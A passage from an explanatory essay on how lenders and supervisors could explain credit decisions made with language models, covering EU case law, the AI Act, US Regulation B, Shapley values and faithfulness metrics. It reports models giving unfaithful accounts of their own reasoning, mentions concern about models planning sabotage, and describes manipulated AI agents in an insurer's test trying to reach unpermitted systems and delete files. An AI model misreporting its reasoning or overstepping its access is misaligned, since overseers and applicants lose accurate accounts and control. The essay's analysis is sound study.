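Both sides can be right, because they have different influences in mind. METR is concerned with elaborate misconduct, such as planning sabotage, which a model would probably have to work out in writing. A lender usually has to worry about much simpler influences. A surname, a postcode or the word "freelance" on page one can bias a summary without the model having to work anything out, just as "a professor thinks it's C" can bias an answer. The hint experiments are a closer guide to these simpler influences, and they give a bank little reason to accept reasoning that doesn't mention the baker's surname as proof that the surname played no part.

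### Whether models can report their internal states

The false account of the sum doesn't settle whether a model could ever inspect its own workings and report on them, or can only repeat how people usually explain such things. There is some evidence that models have a limited ability to inspect their own workings.

Kadavath and colleagues, whom Young cites, showed that language models can predict fairly well whether they will answer a question correctly. Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism that could support such a judgement. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could not find a record of an athlete by that name. The graphs suggest that "can't answer" is the model's default state, and that features for familiar names switch it off. If so, a reply of "I don't know" can depend on an internal signal that tracks whether the name is familiar, whereas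 the remark about carrying the 1 did not match how the model did the addition.

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of this question. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the web page where Anthropic's interpretability team presents its research, summarizes the result as "evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states". Models that can do this could still fail to do it most of the time. Whether a name is familiar is also a much simpler question than why a model recommended against a loan. These results don't suggest that Haiku could have described its estimate of 92 if the researchers had asked more carefully.

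## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

In 2025, a dispute over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month established that people in the European Union have a right to an explanation when an automated system refuses them credit. The system in that dispute was a conventional credit score. It is harder to say whether a lender using a language model could meet the same duty, and the answer depends largely on what one accepts as a reason.

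### More than five years without an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

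The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. It lost in October 2019, and the decision became final. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing further. CK challenged the city's conclusion before a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to tell her.

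According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The agency's explanation was short and easy to follow, but it could not account for the refusal.

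An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed much more: the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

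The judgment does not mention anyone at either company looking at CK's case before the operator refused her. There was accountability in Bovens's sense, since the agency had to justify itself to an authority and to courts that could compel it to act, but the process was very slow. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found against the agency. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide the dispute itself.

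### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated. In effect, the word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If the agency's "equal weighting" gave one result and the real assessment another, it must explain the difference.

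The court also held that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to help a person use her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which let her give her view of an automated decision and contest it. She can hardly do so without understanding why the decision went against her, so an explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as true. In NIST's terms, the court requires both explainability and interpretability, and a bare formula provides only explainability. The court reached a similar result by interpreting the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the law renders it as useful and the Romanian version as relevant, and the court treated these meanings as complementary.

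The court suggested that, for a score like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

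The formula may therefore still be useful, because an expert advising a court could check a short explanation against it. This would work less well with a language model, because even if the lender gave the court all the model's weights, nobody there could use them to check whether the explanation was true.

### When a score counts as the decision

Credit agencies can argue in their defence that they only supply information and that the bank or phone company makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued this after a lender refused a loan to a woman on whom SCHUFA had reported unfavourably. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

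In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU rejected the defence where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that, on those facts, calculating the score is itself the decision. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how the score was calculated.

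This classification also means that Article 22 prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can demand that a human intervene.

The ruling could matter to the baker, whose loan officer has stopped opening the files. If officers at her bank refuse nearly everyone whose one-page summary reads badly, the summary has much the same role as SCHUFA's score, and the officer's signature may not take the summary outside Article 22. Applying the ruling here would extend it, however, because the court was dealing with a probability that one company sold to another, and its argument about the gap depended on three parties being involved. A bank that runs its own model cannot say that it lacks access to the information. These rights also belong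 only to human beings, so the baker has them if she borrows in her own name but probably not if her company does.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) describes the change as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft by the member states did not include the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies until those negotiations end.

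### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes, except those for detecting fraud.

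Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers a decision by a loan officer who reads a model's summary and makes up her own mind. Her bank could comply by saying that a language model summarized the file and that she refused the loan because winter takings had covered the instalment in only four of the past five years. That explains her decision, and it can be true even if nobody knows how the model produced the summary. But if she merely followed the summary, the bank would have to say so to describe the system's role honestly, and the main elements of the decision would be inside the model.

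The date from which anyone can rely on this right is uncertain. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text with the July 2026 amendments marked. On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on the provisions that classify credit systems as high-risk, and those apply only from 2 December 2027. The Act will cover most systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly. A private bank that installs a credit system before that date and never significantly changes its design may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR would still govern a case like CK's.

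The first attempt to use Article 86 in court came early, in a Bulgarian phone company's suit against a customer over unpaid bills. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions that the Sofia District Court sent to the CJEU, including whether a customer may learn which algorithm calculated her invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. The law firm Covington observed in *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) that Article 86 did not yet apply. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) judged in May 2026 that neither this reference nor another one on Article 86 could succeed on that basis yet. Phone billing is also not an obvious high-risk use. In December 2025, the CJEU found a second request in the Yettel dispute manifestly inadmissible for lack of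 sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she missed the qualifying score. The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "length of residence" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and the official commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

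The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so an American lender cannot avoid it by arguing that a score is not a decision. But the lender has to reveal less than European law requires. The commentary expressly allows it to write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough. If the lender uses a scoring system, its reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. As in Europe, it may not give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

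The duty to give reasons is in the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if an agency withdrew its guidance on algorithms. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed narrowing the regulation. The proposal covered indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, but not the duty to give reasons.

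### Dividing a low score between two causes

Suppose an applicant has a low income and has lived at her address for only a few months. The lender compares her with someone who has an ordinary income and a long address history, and requires a score of 68.

| Income | Address history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Long | 80 |
| Low | Long | 70 |
| Ordinary | Short | 74 |
| Low | Short | 50 |

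Low income alone lowers the score by 10 and a short address history alone by 6, but together they lower it by 30. The formula might treat the combination as a sign of a recent crisis. The applicant scores 50, and the lender refuses her. The lender has to say how much each factor contributed to the 30-point drop, but their separate effects add up to only 16.

A common solution uses Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect each has when it is added. Low income lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and by 24 if it is added after the short address history, an average of 17. The short address history lowers the score by 6 points if it is added first and by 20 if it is added second, an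 average of 13. The two averages add up to the full reduction of 30 points.

For any number of factors n, the share of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of factors other than i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the change in the score when the applicant's own values replace the comparison values for only the factors in S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

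The calculation is exact, but part of the answer is a convention. The combination removes 14 points beyond the two separate effects. Shapley's method splits those 14 points equally, although nothing in the lender's formula makes income responsible for half of them.

The result also depends on the baseline, the person the lender compares the applicant with. If that person had also just moved, the address history would account for no points and low income for 24 instead of 17, even though the applicant and the formula are the same. In the United States, the commentary to Regulation B accepts more than one way to choose the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

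### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data, preferably the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. The CJEU suggested an explanation of this kind when it said CK could be told how far a variation in her data would have altered the result. In the example, the lender could tell the applicant that an ordinary income would have raised her score to 74, or a long address history to 70. Either would have been enough, since she needed 68.

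She could not have worked that out from the Shapley values. If she read her shares of 17 and 13 as the points she would gain, she would expect 67 with a better income and 63 with a longer address history, and conclude that neither change would be enough. The shares correctly divide the 30 points between the two factors, but they do not predict what will happen if one factor changes, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to apply again next year.

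Counterfactuals involve choices too. Someone has to decide whether an extra 300 euros a month is a smaller change than three more years at the same address, and a lender could mention only the changes that make it look reasonable. Some counterfactuals are useless as advice but can still help a person contest a decision, which is the purpose of the right. The Vienna court's expert listed date of birth and sex among the data the agency might have processed. CK could do nothing about her date of birth, but if a different sex would have got her the contract, she would have strong grounds for contesting the refusal.

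### A language model in place of the formula

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a language model that reads whatever the applicant sends. Her file includes a payslip and a letter: "I moved to Graz in March to look after my mother. I do not earn much at the moment. I have never missed a bill." The model returns "accept" or "refuse".

Researchers apply Shapley values to language models. Atakishiyev and colleagues report a proposal by Singh and colleagues to explain a particular output by combining such attributions with an explanation in words, the model's stated reasoning and the documents it retrieved. But the calculation needs a list of factors, which a letter does not provide. If the factors are words, removing "not" from the second sentence changes its meaning to the applicant being well paid. The method would then attribute much of the refusal to "not", which a lender could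 not give the applicant as a reason.

Sentences are better units, but facts often appear in several places. Suppose her low income appears in five documents, any one of which is enough to make the model's output 10 points less favourable. Removing one document changes nothing, so a simple deletion test gives each a score of zero. Shapley values give each document 2 points. If her short address history appears only once and has a 6-point effect, it will rank as the top reason, although her income had a larger effect. Treating all the mentions of her income as one factor avoids this, but someone then has to find and group them before the calculation, and so decide in advance what the reasons might be.

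The baseline is no longer a number either. With the scoring formula, the lender could replace a short address history with a long one. If it deletes the sentence about moving to Graz, the model receives a file with no address history, and that gap might itself count against her. If the lender instead writes "I have lived in Graz for twelve years", it tests a different change, and the next sentence about her mother may no longer fit.

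Words and sentences also interact much more than the two factors in the table did. "I have never missed a bill" may count for a lot if the applicant's income is low and very little if it is high. An exact calculation for 20 sentences requires the model's decision on every possible selection of them, which means 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions of the file. Practical methods estimate the shares from a random sample of orders, and 200 orders would need about 4,000 versions. Many of these would be fragments that no applicant would send, so the model's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it treats real files.

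If the model is sensitive to wording, a counterfactual may not vary the applicant's personal data. The smallest change that reverses the refusal might be to replace "I do not earn much" with "I earn a modest wage", which leaves her income the same. That would be an alarming fact about the model, and it would mean that no list of reasons about income and address could fully explain the refusal.

The model's decision can also vary at random between runs. Suppose it refuses the applicant in 55 of 100 runs, and in 45 of 100 when the file shows a long address history. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 2, and if the difference holds, the lender can be fairly confident that the address history matters. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but the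 model then gives whichever answer is slightly more likely, and a small change in wording may be enough to reverse the decision.

You can test an attribution by removing the passages it ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes more often than when you remove passages at random. This test is worth doing, although it relies on the same incomplete files. Tracing the computation inside the model avoids that problem but is not yet practical for a file of this kind. The model's stated reasoning would be the easiest explanation to send to the applicant, but it may omit the factor that decided her case.

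The most defensible method is probably to change facts instead of words. The lender could write ten versions of the file that differ only in phrasing, then run each a hundred times with the original address history and a hundred times with a longer one. If the acceptance rate rose from 22 to 81 percent, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that a longer address history would probably have changed the result. This takes 2,000 runs for one fact but no access to the model's internals, and it comes close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. However, it describes how the model behaves, not the procedure it followed. The court was considering a score, and it has not said whether such a description would be enough when nobody can state the procedure.

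### The case for a simpler model

A lender that must give people reasons can avoid most of these difficulties by making the decision with a model small enough to write out in full, such as the four-line table above. Its owner could send the applicant a short letter explaining that she scored 50 and needed 68, that low income takes off 10 points, a short address history 6, and the two together a further 14, and that improving either would have been enough. She could check the explanation herself, and it would include everything that determined her score.

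Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of well-organized, meaningful fields, as credit records mostly do. Her argument is weaker for letters and other free text, where a language model has most to offer. The table leaves out the applicant's mother and her record of paying bills, so it may refuse people whom a sensible reader would accept.

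Some lenders may want to let the language model decide and then fit a simple formula to its decisions, so that they have reasons to put in the letters. Suppose the formula agrees with the model in 95 cases out of 100. Five applicants would then receive reasons that point to the opposite decision, and nobody could be sure that the other 95 had received the right ones. Such a formula seems unlikely to count as the procedure "actually applied".

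The lender would do better to use the language model to read and the simple model to decide. The language model would extract the applicant's income and the date she moved, citing the page where it found each, and the table would turn them into a score. The language model may still misread a payslip, and nobody may be able to say why. But the applicant knows what she earns, so she can spot the mistake and have it corrected without an explanation of how the model made it. The lender would also need someone to read the letter for whatever the table ignores, and that person would need the authority to overrule the score.

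A simple model does not guarantee an explanation. The Vienna court's expert thought that CK's score came from a mathematical formula that the agency could have disclosed, but CK still spent years in court trying to find out how the agency had assessed her.

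## Financial supervisors' attempts to set a standard of explainability

Someone in CK's position needs to understand one decision, while a bank supervisor needs to know whether the bank understands its models well enough to notice when they go wrong. Supervisors were asking banks for this understanding long before anyone used a language model. Between September 2025 and October 2026, several official bodies tried to define what it should mean for newer AI. They broadly agree that explainability matters more when a customer has a lot to lose, but none sets a numerical minimum that a bank could measure and an examiner could check.

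### Rules written for formulas

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011, was the main American guidance for fifteen years. It describes a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Under the guidance, people who did not build the model should validate it by judging whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose, monitoring it in use and comparing its estimates with later outcomes.

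A validator reviewing a formula that predicts whether borrowers will default can read the equation, see that a higher income lowers the predicted risk, and ask why the builder left out existing debts. A year later, she can check whether about 3 percent of the borrowers with a predicted risk of 3 percent defaulted. Comparing predictions with outcomes in this way works for any model that makes predictions, however obscure its workings. Reviewing a model's assumptions is possible only if somebody wrote them down, which nobody did for a language model.

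*Managing explanations* (2025), an occasional paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines that difficulty. It finds that many existing rules on model risk never mention explainability, although their provisions on documentation, validation and independent review imply it. Those provisions would be hard to meet with complex AI models, and harder with models bought from outside suppliers. Techniques for explaining such models afterwards do not solve the problem, because their results can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

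The paper suggests that supervisors may have to let banks give up some explainability in return for better performance, provided the safeguards are adequate. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, it mentions restricting their use to certain kinds of risk or setting an output floor. If a standard method requires 100 million euros of capital and the bank's own model requires 50 million, a 70 percent floor means the bank must hold 70 million. Examiners can enforce such a floor, and it limits the damage a bad model can do, but it doesn't measure how well anyone understands the model.

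In April 2026 the American banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to summarize loan files must therefore rely on its general risk management and on the OCC's November framework, which calls for stricter controls where failure would have worse consequences. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, British regulators consider that their existing rules, including SS1/23 on model risk, already apply to AI, so the same software could fall under model-risk rules in a bank's London office but not in its New York office.

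### Sound Practice 8

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the most detailed text in June 2026. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is a consultation draft that recommends twelve practices. Sound Practice 8 recommends that institutions understand how explainability differs across types of AI, and that they adopt more explainable AI "if appropriate and feasible" or consider compensating controls.

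The draft defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand how a system gets from inputs to outputs, including which factors contributed and how much each one mattered. It calls this a continuum but does not provide a scale. It says the need for explainability depends on the use. A bank may accept a fraud-detection model that is hard to explain because it catches more fraud, whereas a model that the bank relies on heavily for credit decisions may warrant more explanation. The draft adds that explainability "is not an end in itself" but is valuable because it helps people to hold others to account, assess whether a model is sound and comply with the law.

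Institutions can ask for global or local explanations. A global explanation describes how a system behaves overall, such as the main drivers of credit scores across all borrowers, and a local one describes how it reached a single output. For an agent, a local explanation would trace the reasoning steps, tool use and intermediate decisions that led to the result. The log of tool use is much more reliable than the reasoning steps. The surrounding program writes the log, so an entry showing that the agent opened the baker's credit record at 10.42 is good evidence that it did. The model writes the reasoning steps, which may not reflect why it opened the record.

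The FSB warns institutions not to rely on one explanation method and suggests combining two or more. It also describes Project Noor, in which the BIS, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Saudi central bank are building a prototype for supervisors. The tool is meant to explain a model's logic in plain language and pictures, showing which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to changes in them. A supervisor could use the sensitivity results to test a bank's claims, but the plain-language explanations would also need testing.

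The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. Judging by the summary in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), Practice 8 is much the same in substance: firms should understand how AI systems produce outcomes, favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited. The revisions concern agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the FSB dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final text, the FSB tells firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans". This change is sensible for explainability too, because a manager who thinks of an agent as an employee may accept its account of its own conduct as she would an employee's.

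The FSB does not object to thresholds in general. Its draft says that institutions set performance thresholds for accuracy, stability and other qualities, preferably before they see the results. One of its case studies shows how a bank can reach a decision this way without explaining a model in depth. A large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better than the existing one, which used no AI, and its training data did not represent the data it would meet in use. It was also more complex and so harder to assess. People at the bank reviewed the system as a whole before anyone acted on its outputs, and the bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

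Four days after the FSB's final report, Britain's FCA published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its own testing programmes (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA has long said that it will not write rules specifically for AI. Firms welcomed this but found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied, and a parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year (Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI*, 2026). The Latham & Watkins analysis lists the main areas as duties to consumers, especially vulnerable ones, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It does not list explainability separately. The FCA also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The examples let a firm compare its conduct with that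 of others, but they do not set a score for it to reach.

### Faithfulness and stability under rewording

A supervisor who wanted a numerical standard might start with faithfulness. An examiner could take a sample of explanations, change the fact each one cites, rerun the model and count how often the output changes. The supervisor could then require the output to change in, say, 90 percent of cases.

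But there is no ground truth to grade the explanations against. The FSB notes a milder version of this problem, which is that testers of generative AI sometimes lack verified answers to compare outputs with. A bank can find out what the baker earned, but it has no true account of how the model came to call her income irregular. Any test of faithfulness is therefore indirect, and the choice of test can decide the result. In the repeat of the hint experiments, the models would have failed a 50 percent threshold on one kind of hint under one grading procedure and passed it under the other.

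The examiner also tests only the influences that somebody thought of. A bank could vary income, address and trading history in 500 files, score 95 percent, and never learn that the accountant's name on the tax return affects the model's output.

Stability is easier to measure. The bank rewrites a file in several ways without changing its facts and records the main reason the model gives each time. For k versions, of which n(r) give reason r, the chance that two different versions picked at random give the same reason is

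agreement = Σ_r n(r) × (n(r) − 1) / (k × (k − 1))

Suppose 18 of 20 versions produce "irregular income" and 2 produce "short trading history". The share of pairs that agree is (18 × 17 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19), or 81 percent, while the share of versions that give the most common reason is 90 percent. If the threshold for agreement were 85 percent, the bank could pass or fail by choosing its formula. A supervisor could prevent this by prescribing one.

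Prescribing a formula for stability would not detect explanations that are stable but false. A model that gives income as the reason every time scores 100 percent, whatever it relied on. The FSB's draft notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a language model's output significantly. If rewording the prompt also changes what the model relies on, a faithful explanation should change too. A bank could raise its stability score by instructing the model to mention income first, but this would make the explanations less faithful.

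A stability score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppliers update their models, sometimes without telling customers, so a bank that measured 96 percent in March cannot assume the same score in April, even if the model's name is unchanged. The FSB's draft advises institutions to ask suppliers how much human oversight they provide when releasing updates and new versions. A contract that fixes the version would help more, but only for as long as the supplier keeps that version running.

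### Completeness and the reader's comprehension

Completeness measures how much of what affected an output the explanation mentions. A bank can estimate it from the model's behaviour. Suppose the model recommends refusing the baker in 80 of 100 runs. When the bank replaces every doubtful fact in her file with an ordinary one, refusal recommendations fall by 60, to 20. When it replaces only the two factors the explanation names, irregular income and a short trading history, they fall by 45, to 35. The explanation is therefore 75 percent complete, because 45 is 75 percent of 60.

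If the supervisor required 90 percent, the bank would have to name more factors. It could reach 100 percent without any analysis by naming every fact in the file, but the baker would learn nothing from that. The CJEU rejected a bare formula as an explanation for much the same reason.

The 75 percent also covers only what the bank can change. If the bank rents the model from a supplier, it usually sees only the text that goes in and comes out. The supplier may add its own instructions to every request, and the training data may have biased the model against bakeries, but neither would appear as a factor in the calculation. The FSB lists limited access to information and dependence on third parties among the reasons an institution may be unable to explain a system. Access alone would not be enough, since Anthropic's researchers had all of Haiku's weights and were still satisfied with their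 graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The way to measure whether readers understand an explanation is to question them. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an FCA experiment that gave consumers different kinds of explanation for credit decisions and separately measured how well they judged the scenarios, how confident they were and how well they understood. Separate measures make sense because readers can feel confident about something they have misunderstood. A supervisor might require that 80 percent of readers answer most of a short quiz correctly.

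A convincing but false explanation would pass the quiz, because the reader's answers are compared with the explanation and not with the model. Most adults would do well in a quiz on Haiku's false account of carrying the 1, for example. Planting errors in some of the scenarios makes the quiz more demanding, because readers have to notice them. They will mostly catch errors in facts they already know, such as their own income. Testing this is well worth doing, but it does not show whether the rest of the explanation is true.

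Differences between audiences also make a standard hard to set. The FSB's draft says that customers, auditors, risk managers, supervisors and boards need different information. Suppose that 90 percent of loan officers and 55 percent of customers pass the quiz on the same text. With equal numbers of each, the average is 72.5 percent, which clears a threshold of 70 even though nearly half the customers failed. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the bank would then need a separate text and test for each audience. Broniatowski seems right here that no single measure can apply to everyone, and that a measure for one known audience might work.

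### Predicting the next output

The last candidate standard is whether a reader can predict what the model will do next. In a footnote, the FSB defines interpretability as how easily someone can predict a model's behaviour, and equates this with how well a person can understand why the model made a decision. But people can predict something without understanding it, as when they use a printed table to predict tides without knowing what causes them.

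To measure prediction, a bank shows loan officers some of the model's explanations, gives them new files and asks what the model will recommend. Raw accuracy is misleading. If the model recommends approval for 90 percent of files, an officer who always guesses "approve" is right 90 percent of the time. A fairer measure is

gain = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the officer's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. An officer who is right 92 percent of the time has a gain of 0.02 / 0.10, or 20 percent. The bank also needs a comparison group who saw the same past files and recommendations without the explanations, because people pick up a model's habits from experience.

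This score has a ceiling for language models because their output can vary between runs on the same file. If the model recommends approving a borderline file in 55 of 100 runs, even an officer who knows that figure will be right only 55 percent of the time on average. Applicants are most likely to want an explanation for borderline files, where the score partly measures the model's randomness. A new version of the model would also require a new group of officers, since the first group will have learned how the old version behaves.

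Prediction is still the best of the five candidates, because false explanations often lead to false predictions, which the bank can count without seeing inside the model. Some false explanations still pass this test. For example, someone who believes that Haiku adds by carrying the 1 will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. Their predictions will be wrong only for the sums Haiku gets wrong, which are the ones a reviewer would most want to foresee.

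A bank could reasonably set itself a target for one version of one model, one task and one group of readers. For example, it might require that officers who read the model's explanations predict its behaviour at least 15 points better than colleagues who did not. It would not make sense for a supervisor to impose the same threshold on fraud alerts, insurance claims and loan summaries, because these tasks differ in how predictable the system is without explanations and in the consequences of a wrong prediction.

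### Controls in place of an explanation

Supervisors cannot say how much explanation is enough, so they rely heavily on compensating controls when there is too little. The FSB lists tighter limits on what a system may be used for, comparison with another model, tests with unusual or extreme inputs, stricter data management, more extensive validation, and closer human scrutiny of outputs.

Limits on use can work without anyone understanding the system. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An explanation of why it tried would have helped its developers, but denying the agent's account permission to delete anything protects the files even without an explanation.

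Reviewers can compare a model's outputs with another model's to choose which cases to check. If a bank runs 1,000 applications through both its language model and a simple scoring table, and the two disagree on 60, staff can read those 60 files instead of all 1,000. They will miss any mistake that both models make, which is why the FSB's draft says comparison is most useful when the other model uses different data or methods.

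Testing can put a likely upper limit on the error rate. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries against their files and find no serious error, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, since at a rate of 1 percent they would have had only about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 200 serious errors in 20,000 summaries a year. The test does not show which summaries contain these errors, and it provides little evidence about the next version of the model or about kinds of file that were rare in the sample.

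How well human review can substitute for an explanation depends on whether the reviewer can check the output against something. An officer can compare a summary with the 140 pages it summarizes and find a mistake without knowing how the model made it. If the model instead predicts that the baker will default within five years, nothing in the file can confirm or refute it. The officer can only form her own view and compare it with the model's prediction. An explanation matters more in that case, and extra review is a weaker substitute.

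No control of this kind shows why the bank refused the baker. The head of lending could properly rely on a good average across 20,000 files as evidence before an ombudsman that the bank behaved responsibly, but that average does not meet a legal duty to tell an individual applicant why the bank refused her.

Under the FSB's draft, if controls cannot bring the risk within an institution's own risk appetite and tolerance, the institution considers a more explainable system or one without AI, even if it performs worse. The draft comes no closer to setting a cut-off, and each institution decides where its own lies. The FSB could not enforce a cut-off because its decisions are not binding. However, banks must answer to their national supervisors, which can ask them to justify a large appetite for risk.

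### Judging the decision instead of the mechanism

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until early 2025, has proposed that supervisors judge decisions instead of the mechanisms that produce them. A supervisor would ask whether the bank had good grounds for refusing the baker, but would not require it to trace how the model reached that decision.

Checking a decision against the file suits cases where a clear standard exists. Suppose the bank's rule requires winter takings to have covered the instalment in each of the past five years, and the file shows they did so in only four. Anyone with the file, the rule and some arithmetic can confirm that the refusal follows from the rule, whether a language model, an officer or a spreadsheet found the shortfall.

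The approach is weaker when the same good ground applies to many people and the bank uses it against only some of them. Suppose that 200 applicants fail the five-year rule, 100 with local surnames and 100 with foreign ones. The bank refuses 30 of the first group and 60 of the second, and makes exceptions for the rest. Each refusal is correct under the rule, so an examiner who judged them one at a time would find nothing wrong. She would have to review the decisions together and compare the two groups, including the people the bank accepted. This still requires no knowledge of the mechanism, which counts in favour of the proposal. Good grounds may also not be enough under European law, because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

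The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argues that people already accept human decisions without a full account of how they were made. Its *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) divides explainability into five kinds. Process explainability covers the steps taken and who took them. Design explainability covers the model's purpose and main features, and data explainability covers the information used to train and operate it. Model explainability requires knowledge of the model's inner workings, while rationale explainability identifies the factors that mattered most to a particular output.

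Debevoise points out that a loan officer cannot provide model explainability about herself. She may not know whether her general view of the economy affected her decision, or why she doubted that an applicant's second income would last. Lawyers who interview a student for a summer job may each give a different reason for hiring her. Neither the applicant nor the student can demand the exact weight of every factor, and the American duty to give reasons covers only the principal ones. Debevoise concludes that companies can already explain most decisions made with generative AI as well as people expect human decision-makers to explain theirs. It does not recommend leaving hiring decisions to AI alone.

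The comparison is fair for model explainability but harder to make for the rationale. Debevoise imagines a tool that scores job applications and supposes that it could identify the two factors that weighed most. But the firm also says that a language model's own account of why it produced an output will almost certainly be inaccurate. If so, parity depends on the company identifying the two factors another way, such as by running the tool repeatedly on altered applications.

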